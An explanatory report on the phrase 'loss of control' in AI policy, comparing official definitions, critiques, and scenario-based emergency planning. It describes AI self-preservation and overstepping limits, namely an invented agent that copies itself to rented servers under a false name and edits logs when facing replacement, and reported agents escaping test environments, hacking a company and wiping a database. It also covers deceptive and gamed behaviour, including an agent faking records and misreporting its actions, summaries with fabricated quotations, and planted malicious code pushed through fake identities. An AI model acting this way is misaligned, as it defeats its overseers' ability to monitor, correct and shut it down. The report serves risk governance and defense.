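# Defenses of "loss of control" as a name for AI misalignment risk

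## What "loss of control" means and the objection to it

"Loss of control" is the name that governments and AI companies commonly give to a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the four systemic risks that developers have to assess, and a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, counts it among the critical safety incidents that they should report. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which looks at AI research and at other safety-critical industries, finds no common and clear definition that a regulator could act on, and writers still dispute whether the loss has to be permanent. A separate objection concerns the picture that the phrase puts in people's heads.

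### Misalignment, rogue AI and two ways of losing control

The worry usually starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They adjust it repeatedly so that its outputs score better, but the score can reward the wrong thing, a problem specialists call goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a study in which people rated an AI system's text summaries under time pressure. With training, the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some contained fake quotations that the raters took for real. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers rewarded one program for picking up a coin in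 a video game, but at first the coin was always in the same place. The program learned to go to that place and kept going there after the coin had moved.

An AI system can be misaligned and still be under human control. An early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a philosophy professor was misaligned, but its makers could still change it or switch it off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, and that a misaligned one may too if the safety measures around it are good enough.

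A rogue AI is an autonomous system that acts against human instructions and resists correction. The usual explanation for this resistance is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, holds resources and has no overseer who might interfere. A system good enough at pursuing goals will therefore tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, even without malice. The stock example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once someone has switched it off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but key ones assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, which the *International AI Safety Report* treats as plainly wrong. It would be a takeover if AI systems went on to seize decisive power over humanity against its will.

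All of this belongs to what the same report calls active loss of control, where AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them in any meaningful way, even though no system resists. This can happen because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, or because people trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Research on "automation bias" has found many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. Competition can also lead a company or government to delegate more than it would like in order to keep up.

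### Two invented stories

A hypothetical case illustrates active loss of control. A company runs an AI agent that maintains the software in its data centres, with the goal of keeping the service up. One of the files the agent can read is a plan to replace it next month. The agent rents servers elsewhere under a false company name, copies itself onto them and edits the logs to hide the transfer. When the engineers notice the bill, they shut down the original, but the copies keep running in places the engineers cannot find and keep acquiring servers.

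The passive example, also invented, takes twenty years. A welfare ministry buys an AI system to assess benefit claims. At first officials check every decision, then one in a hundred, then none, because the checks cost money and hardly ever change anything. The treasury builds its forecasts on the system's outputs. The courts, short of judges, let another system sort the appeals. The civil servants who knew the old rules retire. Then a new government wins an election on a promise to change who gets what. The minister signs the order, but her officials cannot tell her which of forty connected systems would have to change, or what else would change with them. They could switch everything off that afternoon, but several million people would go without money by Friday, so nobody does, and the government drops its promise.

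Of the two cases, "loss of control" probably makes most people think of something like the runaway agent. This is a guess about readers, but specialists also tend to focus on that kind of case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that discussion of the risk is typically about takeover by capable and misaligned AI. In early 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted that active, unintended loss had received the largest share of researchers' attention and passive loss very little study. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to the active kind. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* names two film machines as the archetypes of public anxiety about AI, HAL 9000, which kills its crew by following the logic of its mission, and Skynet, which turns on humanity to preserve itself. Both are single machines that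 kill people, so neither resembles the benefits office.

Official definitions of "loss of control", including the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), cover people passively ceding control. The objection still applies because it concerns the meaning that legislators and journalists remember after they have forgotten the definition. If they take the term to mean an escape, then the money, tests and laws will go to preventing escapes. The argument has three versions, which different people hold for different reasons.

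### A machine with a will of its own

One version of the objection is that control is lost to somebody, so the phrase "loss of control" suggests an adversary inside the computer with desires and emotions. On this view, that picture is both false and convenient for the people who built the system.

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models acted far outside the limits their testers had meant to set, and headlines described them as "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, quotes Seth as responding that such anthropomorphic language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Seth told the BBC that the agents in the Anthropic case had done just what human beings told them to do. Ahmed adds that there is a motive for saying that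 models "escape", as prisoners do, or "hallucinate", when other software would be said to malfunction. If the public believes that the agents act on their own, human responsibility for them fades. Ahmed uses researcher Kate Crawford's phrase for this, "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, client and user can each shift responsibility to the next.

Seth objected again a few weeks later, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold another incident as a saga of civilisations and brave comrades. In that incident, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Seth said that agents follow their code as water runs downhill. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) pairs his remark with one from the economist Christian Catalini, who thinks the story hides the real cause, which is that developers had repeatedly trained the agents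 on just this kind of problem. Poibeau, in *The Wrong Question?*, finds the same confusion in institutions that describe AI systems as autonomous agents but govern them as permanently controllable artifacts.

The smaller of two objections to this is that Seth criticises "going rogue", and extending the criticism to "loss of control" takes an extra step. When a driver loses control of a car on ice, nobody thinks the car has intentions. "Loss of control" implies an adversary only because of the words used around it, so a careful writer could in principle keep the phrase and drop those words, though this may be difficult. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that although the agents are not human, it is extremely hard to describe the Hugging Face incident without anthropomorphic language.

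The objection also has a factual problem. In one case Ahmed describes, an agent in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to the institute, the behaviour appeared without specific prompting. Code and training caused it, as with everything such a system does, but no one told the agent to do it. "Misalignment" refers to that gap between what people asked for and what they got, and the gap exists even if the agent is comparable to water on a slope. Seth's point about language and responsibility still stands, but his suggestion that the systems merely followed orders is true of some incidents at most.

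### Slow failures with many causes

A legislature that hears "loss of control" and pictures a runaway agent will want to know whether a model can copy itself, whether it deceives its testers and whether the off switch works. The welfare ministry's systems pass all of these tests. The ministry's problems came from budgets, retirements, procurement and the way forty systems came to depend on one another, none of which would show up in a model's test results. This is perhaps the most damaging objection for anyone who has to write rules, because a legislature that pictures the wrong risk will require the wrong safeguards.

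The alternative has at least two names in the literature. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to the subject, contrasts a quick, overt takeover with an "accumulative" loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the loss of control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

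Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and report that anthropomorphic ideas of AI prevail in them. Almost none of the papers discusses the conditions on which any AI future depends, such as investment, chips, infrastructure and politics. Instead, they present AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply grow. The reviewers want attention to move from the worst imaginable consequence to how societies embed the technology.

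The review covers papers found by searching two databases for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so it would include many about rogue machines whatever the wider field was studying. "Loss of control" was not among the listed search terms. The review is therefore good evidence about the literature on existential risk but weak evidence that the phrase "loss of control" causes the neglect of passive loss. Passive loss may also get less study because a laboratory can quickly test a model for deception but cannot run a comparable test on a government ministry.

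### Control of the AI, or of what people care about

Chin and colleagues ask what people would lose in a "loss of control", and complain that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals", ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a person who hopes to win an honest lottery does not control the draw. The definition does not mention AI. In their example, a farmer whose mastery over his field brings a splendid harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook.

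On their account, whoever is in control needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the one that let humanity notice the thinning ozone layer, agree to ban the chemicals responsible and carry out the ban. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans ("requisite variety", a term borrowed from cybernetics). And the parts of their organisation must work towards roughly the same goals. AI can damage any of the four without acquiring power of its own, so humans can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine gains that ability.

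The usual definition is ambiguous when applied to the invented ministry, but this one gives a clear answer. Officials can in a sense stop the systems, since the switch is there, but the new government can't set a goal for the welfare system and reach it, which was the reason for having a government. The authors allow that the reverse is also possible, and that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system. They point out that much of the literature assumes that losing control of AI leads to losing control of the world, often without showing concretely how.

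The definition that Chin and colleagues use is very broad. By their account, people lose control whenever they miss a train, and governments lose it when they lose elections. A regulator could hardly list that as a systemic risk. They respond by asking in each case who has lost control, at what level, and whether they can recover it. For example, the payments company Klarna gave an AI system work that it equated with that of 700 customer-service agents, then began hiring people again after its service deteriorated. Its loss of control was therefore real but recoverable. This emphasis on recovery brings the discussion close to the official definitions, which also depend on whether people can regain control. Although theirs is the most radical of the three versions, Chin and colleagues keep using the phrase "loss of control" and offer their framework as a complement to work on constraining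 AI.

### The replies

Defenders of the phrase have four replies, though few defenders answer these critics by name, so this report has to reconstruct some of the exchange. The first reply is that the term was always broad, since official definitions cover people giving control away as well as machines undermining it. The second is that policymakers need concrete scenarios, and an account with actors, steps and an outcome gives them something to test for and legislate against. Third, some defenders would grant that takeover is the less likely danger but still want a name that evokes it, because the worst outcomes account for most of what is at stake. The fourth reply is that gradual failures, if left alone long enough, also end in a loss of control that people cannot realistically reverse.

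## The reply that the term was always meant broadly

Defenders of the term can answer critics by pointing to official texts, many of which define "loss of control" to include people giving control away as well as machines taking it. They can then argue that anyone who takes the term to mean only AI escaping human control has misread it. This argument is a reconstruction from the wording of the documents below, none of which contains it in quite this form. Whether it works depends partly on what "broad" means, because a definition can include very minor losses and still require an AI system to cause them.

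### Before there were definitions

The worry is much older than the official wording. The *International AI Safety Report* names Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener as pioneers who expressed it, though they did not all have the same thing in mind. Turing mentioned machines taking control once, in a piece published only after his death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that he cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines never take control. Wiener, writing in 1960, worried that a machine could act so fast that it finished a badly specified job before anyone could correct it, without ever rebelling. He wanted people to be quite sure that the purpose they had put into such a machine was the one they really had.

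Engineers in some other industries use the phrase with no adversary in mind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flightpath, and in the car industry that a vehicle has swerved off the driver's intended path. In defence, however, it can also mean that an enemy has gained control of a nuclear weapon.

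Some writers think people could lose control of AI once it is more intelligent than they are, and others speak only of superintelligence. Stix and colleagues point out that the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, in "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control" (2022), requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". His broader wording allows for less capable machines, but it doesn't settle whether a ministry that stops checking its systems has lost control of them.

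This history shows that people have long worried about more than rebellion, but it is weak evidence of what anyone meant by "loss of control", since Turing and Wiener were describing a danger rather than defining a term.

### The Bletchley summit

The best early evidence for the reply is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published the week before it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper has two headings under loss of control. The first is that humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems, and only the second is that future systems might actively reduce human control. The paper attributes the handover to economic and geopolitical incentives, according to the extracts in *UK government publishes Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a forum post. It presents the idea that AI might seek influence for itself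 as contested.

The paper also gave present-day examples. The Philippine news site Rappler listed recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients, the economy's growing reliance on AI, and people who overestimate how reliable generative AI is. None of these examples involves a machine resisting anyone, so the claim that governments began with the rogue machine and added the rest later would be wrong in this case.

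The word "misaligned" makes the first heading slightly too narrow. Read literally, the heading covers only people who hand control to systems with the wrong aims. The systems in the invented welfare ministry may have had exactly the aims officials gave them, and the government still could not change its policy.

The summit's agenda gave less detail about the term. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* divided the risks into misuse and loss of control. It described the latter only as risks from advanced AI, which people would want to act in line with what they value and intend. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record a roundtable titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The chair's statement from the summit, also published by the UK government, lists loss of control as one of three particularly pressing concerns, alongside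 misuse and sudden leaps in capability.

Government scientists had also written a companion paper, GO-Science (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, reported that the paper set out three routes to catastrophe. The first was a self-improving system that works against human interests without oversight. The second was a single company becoming dominant and its technology then failing. The third was over-reliance, in which people give AI more control over critical systems they no longer fully understand and become "irreversibly dependent". This is close to passive loss of control, but the paper listed it separately from the system that escapes oversight. People in government were clearly aware of the slow danger in 2023, although they did not always call it "loss of control".

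### What the expert bodies wrote

The Gladstone Action Plan, an American policy report from 2024, is the clearest exception to the reply. It defines loss of control, in a passage Stix and colleagues quote, as a failure in which a future AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition matches the picture the critics complain about.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by 96 experts, defines loss of control more broadly. In its scenarios, at least one general-purpose AI system is outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. People could lose that ability without any act by the machine. The report also describes passive loss of control, and a diagram divides active loss by whether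 somebody designed or instructed the system to undermine control. A person might do that out of malice or because they believe AI should succeed humanity.

Passive loss then gets one paragraph in a chapter of about ten pages. The rest deals with active loss, the kind researchers have studied most. This is a problem for the reply, because the experts who defined the term broadly also reported that their field mostly discussed one part of it.

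A few months later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gave nearly the same definition and included both kinds of loss, "passively ceding control" and AI systems actively undermining control measures in pursuit of their own goals. Its advice on assessing the risk was narrower, because it said that assessment "depends heavily" on forecasting the abilities an AI system would need to undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports the reply more than any of the other texts. It changes "depends heavily" to "depends partly", and it says that loss of control could also happen gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, or because people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Over a hundred people from 13 countries contributed to this edition.

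The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the other large consensus document, broadened its definition of loss of control but narrowed its chapter on the subject, which is about machines that evade oversight. The definition used to require that there be no clear path to regaining control, but now requires that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". It therefore covers losses that people could reverse only at extreme cost. A footnote refers passive loss of control to the chapter on human autonomy, which covers it only in part. The loss of control chapter also treats everyday cases of unintended AI behavior as reliability problems. It lists three conditions that together would allow a loss of control: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. The ministry's systems meet only the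 third condition.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, define loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight can fail because a system evades it or because nobody is doing it, so the definition seems to cover passive loss. But the warning signs they list are deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, which are signs of a runaway agent. They also recommend that governments establish a clear, shared definition, which would be odd if everyone already understood the term broadly.

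### Laws, bills and the EU's code

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* reproduces the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice. The definition's first sentence describes risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the model to resist or the loss to last. The ministry might well qualify, because its officials could not reliably modify the systems, even though they could shut them down.

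The second sentence lists where such risks may come from: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI. All eight are properties or behaviors of a model. The list omits retirements, budget cuts and people's habit of trusting computers. The word "may" leaves the list open, so a regulator could add them, but a compliance officer at an AI company will probably start with the eight listed items.

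California's Senate Bill 53 treats loss of control as a kind of "critical safety incident". An incident normally happens on a particular day, such as when an agent copies itself to a rented server. In the ministry's twenty years, there is no obvious day on which anyone would have filed a report. This suggests that even a broadly defined term can become narrower when a law uses it, though this is an inference from the category and not from the wording of the statute. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists Illinois Senate Bill 315 alongside the European and Californian texts as places where the concept has appeared.

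The broadest definition comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control scenarios are. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, lists seven conditions joined by "or", so an AI system has to meet only one of them.

A system meets the first part of the definition if it behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, and the second if it deviates from rules its designers or operators have set. Both are very easy to meet. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would meet the first, and one that promises a customer a refund against company policy would meet the second.

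The third part covers a system that changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation, such as an agent that edits its own list of permitted commands. This would count even if the agent added commands only to finish its task.

The fourth limb is met when a system operates beyond the scope that people intended. Anil Seth remarked that the agents in the Anthropic incident had only done what human beings told them to do. Under the fourth limb that would be irrelevant, because a system can follow the instructions people typed and still exceed the scope they intended.

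The fifth item, pursuing goals other than the intended ones, is close to the definition of misalignment. Even the video-game program that kept running to the coin's old location would qualify. The sixth, subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, is probably the only one that most people would call loss of control without prompting.

The last clause is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If the closing words apply to the whole list, the definition excludes the chatbot and the refund, since neither harms humanity. The semicolons between the clauses suggest that the words apply only to the last one, though "otherwise" may imply that the earlier clauses describe harmful behaviour too. The Department of Energy would be looking at catastrophes under the first reading and at nearly every bug in an AI product under the second.

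The bill's definition has the lowest threshold of any of these, but it doesn't cover cases like the welfare ministry's, in which people simply stop checking. Every part of the definition requires the AI system to do something it shouldn't. The ministry's systems follow their programming, keep to their rules and work within the scope that officials gave them, which the officials themselves kept widening.

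### Slow erosion, but by machines

Mariami Tkeshelashvili came close to stating this reply explicitly in February 2026, in IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about a new report she co-wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology. She said that loss of control in 2026 "isn't about robots taking over" but about a gradual erosion of human oversight that was already happening. She said the most dangerous scenario is one in which people lose control so gradually that they don't notice until it is too late. Her co-author Steven Kelly described the threat as one to human agency itself, whichever nation develops the technology.

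Her examples, however, are models in research settings that deceive evaluators, modify code to avoid being shut down or manipulate their operators. In the progression she describes, a model withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, "all while appearing normal most of the time". The report's five severity levels follow the same pattern. At the third level people can still intervene and correct the course, but at the fourth they may be losing that ability, and the system may be concealing what it does and working against its safeguards.

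IST therefore has a broad view of how long a loss of control can take but a fairly conventional view of what causes it. The ministry's oversight also eroded over years, but no model deceived anyone. Tkeshelashvili's own examples would not support someone who quoted her line about erosion as proof that the term includes passive loss.

### The definitions side by side

The table compares the definitions on three questions. It leaves out the California and Illinois bills and the 2023 British paper, whose two headings are not a definition.

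| Definition | Must the AI act against people? | Is passive loss included? | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone Action Plan, 2024 | In effect yes: it "escapes" | No | In effect yes: all efforts to contain it fail |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | No | Yes, by name | Nearly: no clear path back |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | No | Yes, expressly | Nearly: no clear path back |
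| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | No | Not named, but the first sentence leaves room | No |
| Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | No, if oversight fails for another reason | Not named, but the wording leaves room | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No, but it must depart from what people intended or behave harmfully | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not in the definition; yes in the chapter | The chapter sends it elsewhere | No: extremely costly recovery is enough |
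| IST, February 2026 | It must diverge from authorised limits | Not in the examples | Not stated |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | Yes, and gradual disempowerment too | Nearly: no clear path back |

Some of these answers depend on interpretation. "No clear path to regaining control" could mean that control cannot be regained, or only that nobody can yet see how to regain it. Stix and colleagues take the phrase to imply that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult. They contrast it with the Code of Practice, which does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

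### Whether "always" holds

The claim that the term was always meant broadly is false if taken literally. The Gladstone definition describes an escape, and the senators' bill does not cover passive loss. But since at least October 2023, some of the most prominent official documents on AI risk have counted people handing over control as a form of losing it. So the reply is right that nobody had to stretch the term recently to fit the critics' concerns.

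What researchers meant by "loss of control" is harder to establish than how they defined it. The *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* survey found widely varying ideas about the term's scope. Some researchers focus on a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, some on society's slowly increasing dependence on AI, and some on losing control of the systems in use today. Surveying them together makes the term look broad even if each group means something narrow by it. Researchers who start from a broad definition often then study one part of it, as Uuk and colleagues do with unintended active loss and Apollo Research does with pathways that an AI system carries out itself.

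The critics' objection was about how readers understand the term from the start. Rappler reported the British paper's examples of people ceding control but built its headline on AI that seeks to reduce human control. The interviewer in the IST piece began by asking readers to set aside a robot uprising, presumably because she expected them to be picturing one. Specialists can read the term narrowly too. The 2026 report's definition could be cited as proof that the term is broad, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts it because, on the paper's reading, it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. Its reason is practical, since the worst cases need a different kind of emergency response, and it allows that an irrecoverable loss need not end in extinction.

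A headline, an interview and one specialist paper can't show what most legislators think, and a survey might find that they understand the term well. But even without a survey, pointing to broad definitions doesn't refute the critics, who say that the phrase makes people picture an escape. If people picture one despite the broad definitions, the misunderstanding seems even harder to correct.

The reply is stronger where companies have agreed to work from a text. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act agrees to assess the risk as the Code defines it, however its executives understand the term. But the texts that most plainly include passive loss don't commit companies to anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, and the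 *International AI Safety Report* recommends no specific policies. The Code could cover passive loss but doesn't name it, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if it became law, would leave it out.

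## The reply that policymakers need concrete scenarios

A company that signs the Code of Practice agrees to assess the risk of loss of control, but its staff can't learn from the definition what to watch for or whom to contact. Defenders of the term can argue that a concrete scenario gives staff this information. An engineer can look out for an agent that rents servers without approval, but she can't do much with a warning that AI may erode human agency. If "loss of control" makes people picture an incident, that may be an advantage, since governments know how to plan for incidents. This defence is again a reconstruction, because the sources below argue for scenarios, warning signs and emergency plans but don't set out to answer critics of the phrase.

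### From scenario to response

Flood planners already work this way. They start with a scenario, such as a week of heavy rain on melting snow. The threat model is the causal path from there to the harm: the river rises, the embankment gives way at the bend, and the hospital behind it floods. A gauge upstream gives the warning sign. The plan sets a threshold, say four metres, and names the duty officer who must act when the water reaches it. The response is to move the patients. Each link depends on the others. If nobody reads the gauge, the patients won't be moved in time, and without a threshold the officer may not know when to act.

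No source on AI gives all six links in this order, but several give some of them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly when they will come or what form they will take. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios. RAND runs exercises in which participants play a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend how the government should respond to a scenario about advanced AI.

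### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research looked for loss of control scenarios and found few that a planner could use. They reviewed 130 works and kept passages that explained in some causal detail how an outcome could come about and that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage.

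Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used the plot to define three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, as when an AI system escalates a conflict until both sides are bombing each other. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Since none was a Deviation, they conclude that writers don't use "loss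 of control" for small failures, and that regulators shouldn't either.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss at $1.4 billion of damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. But the least costly of their 12 scenarios does about $30 billion of damage, so they could have drawn the line twenty times higher without reclassifying any of them. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so the plot has only one dimension and can't show a loss that costs little each year but never ends.

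The practical advice from Stix and colleagues doesn't depend on a particular scenario. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, and at what level, so Stix and colleagues focus on the conditions under which people deploy the system. They begin with its deployment context, meaning what it is for and where it runs. A system that transcribes old files for an army is less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets. They then consider its affordances, the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, and its permissions, which are what its developers authorise it to do with those means. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site and read the posts but not have permission to publish any.

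Stix and colleagues would grant a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. They would also refuse a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. They don't expect the rule to hold forever, because a restricted system is less useful and its owners will want to loosen the restrictions. A more capable system might also persuade people to loosen them.

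### Warning signs and the people who act on them

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies a method from military intelligence to AI. During the Cold War, American analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as building up equipment, and then watched for them. The paper calls an AI behaviour worth watching for an "indicator" and evidence that it has occurred an "indication". Its seven indicators are scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned while in use.

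Their severity levels depend partly on how widely these behaviours appear. Sporadic cases in products count as Level 2, and widespread incidents as Level 4.

The coding agent that wiped the database shows how hard it is to apply such levels. It also created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this kind of behaviour, and the presence of three indicators in a single case is one of their criteria for Level 4 ("severe"). Yet they also describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds more like Level 2. Stix and colleagues class it as a Deviation, which they don't count as a loss of control. An official using both documents wouldn't know whether to escalate the incident or treat it as an ordinary software fault.

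Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world is at now, and they leave concrete mitigation strategies to later publications. RAND's emergency-preparedness report, by Somani and colleagues, is more specific about who should act. They want AI developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, though they assign these tasks to developers generally rather than to a named duty officer. They also want governments to consider making developers report incidents, protect whistleblowers and share information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. But they found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* asked for such thresholds to be agreed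 in advance.

### Writing a policy into a story

Scenarios can also test a policy before anyone adopts it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI might doom humanity within a few years. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is acting against their own interests for no apparent reason. If no such story is possible, something is probably wrong with the policy.

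One of its examples is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company has a system that may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the system, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma. The group accepts that liability could still help as part of a larger package, or in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

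The best evidence for the method is a mistake the group found in its own work. In a newer scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but it noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to build the technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match. This is one self-reported case, but it's easy to see how a pause could have appeared in a list of recommendations without anyone noticing that the technology was missing.

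Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar case for scenarios in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He says that working through the future year by year forces him to think of things he would otherwise miss. In one of the war games that fed into *AI 2027*, players had advanced AI build reliable lie detectors, which let two governments check each other's compliance with a treaty. But the president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo adds that a written forecast lets readers hold its author to account when events go differently.

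Good scenarios do seem hard to write. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year, and when AI Futures Project held a contest for other people's scenarios, it received about 15, most of them poor. The group thinks that even a one-page story is better than none.

### An agent that rents its own servers

The invented agent that copies itself onto rented servers can serve as a test of the whole chain, with its story as the scenario.

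To rent the servers, the agent needs a way to open accounts, a way to pay, and enough time before anybody notices. This threat model already suggests precautions. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An agent that restarts servers doesn't need to open accounts, so the company can withhold that access. If the agent sometimes needs to rent extra capacity, the company can cap its spending and have a person approve each account.

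The precaution might fail, so the company also needs warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several for this behaviour, including anomalous requests to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to move data out. But this agent edits the logs, so the company has to collect the evidence somewhere the agent can't change it. In the story the engineers found out from the bill, which might arrive a month late. A bank alert whenever the company pays someone new would arrive within minutes. If the company had planned only to "monitor the agent", it could easily have relied on the logs.

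The company can then decide to suspend the agent over a single unapproved account, and to alert people outside the company if there are signs that the agent has copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* goes further and proposes immediate international escalation when a model's weights leave the developer's systems or the developer loses control, even before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is so little time to intervene.

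The person responsible could be the security engineer on call, as long as she can suspend the agent without asking a manager who would rather keep the service running. She would cancel the agent's credentials, have the cloud provider freeze the rented servers and start looking for copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containing an incident from neutralising the threat, and advises against relaxing containment too early, since a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

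The response is the weakest part here. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. In the original story, the copies kept running in places the engineers couldn't find. But the company at least knows what it would have to do and can practise it.

### A ministry that stops checking

The example of the invented welfare ministry also already includes a scenario, and its threat model is clear enough. Officials lose the ability to change the policy as checks lapse and systems come to depend on one another.

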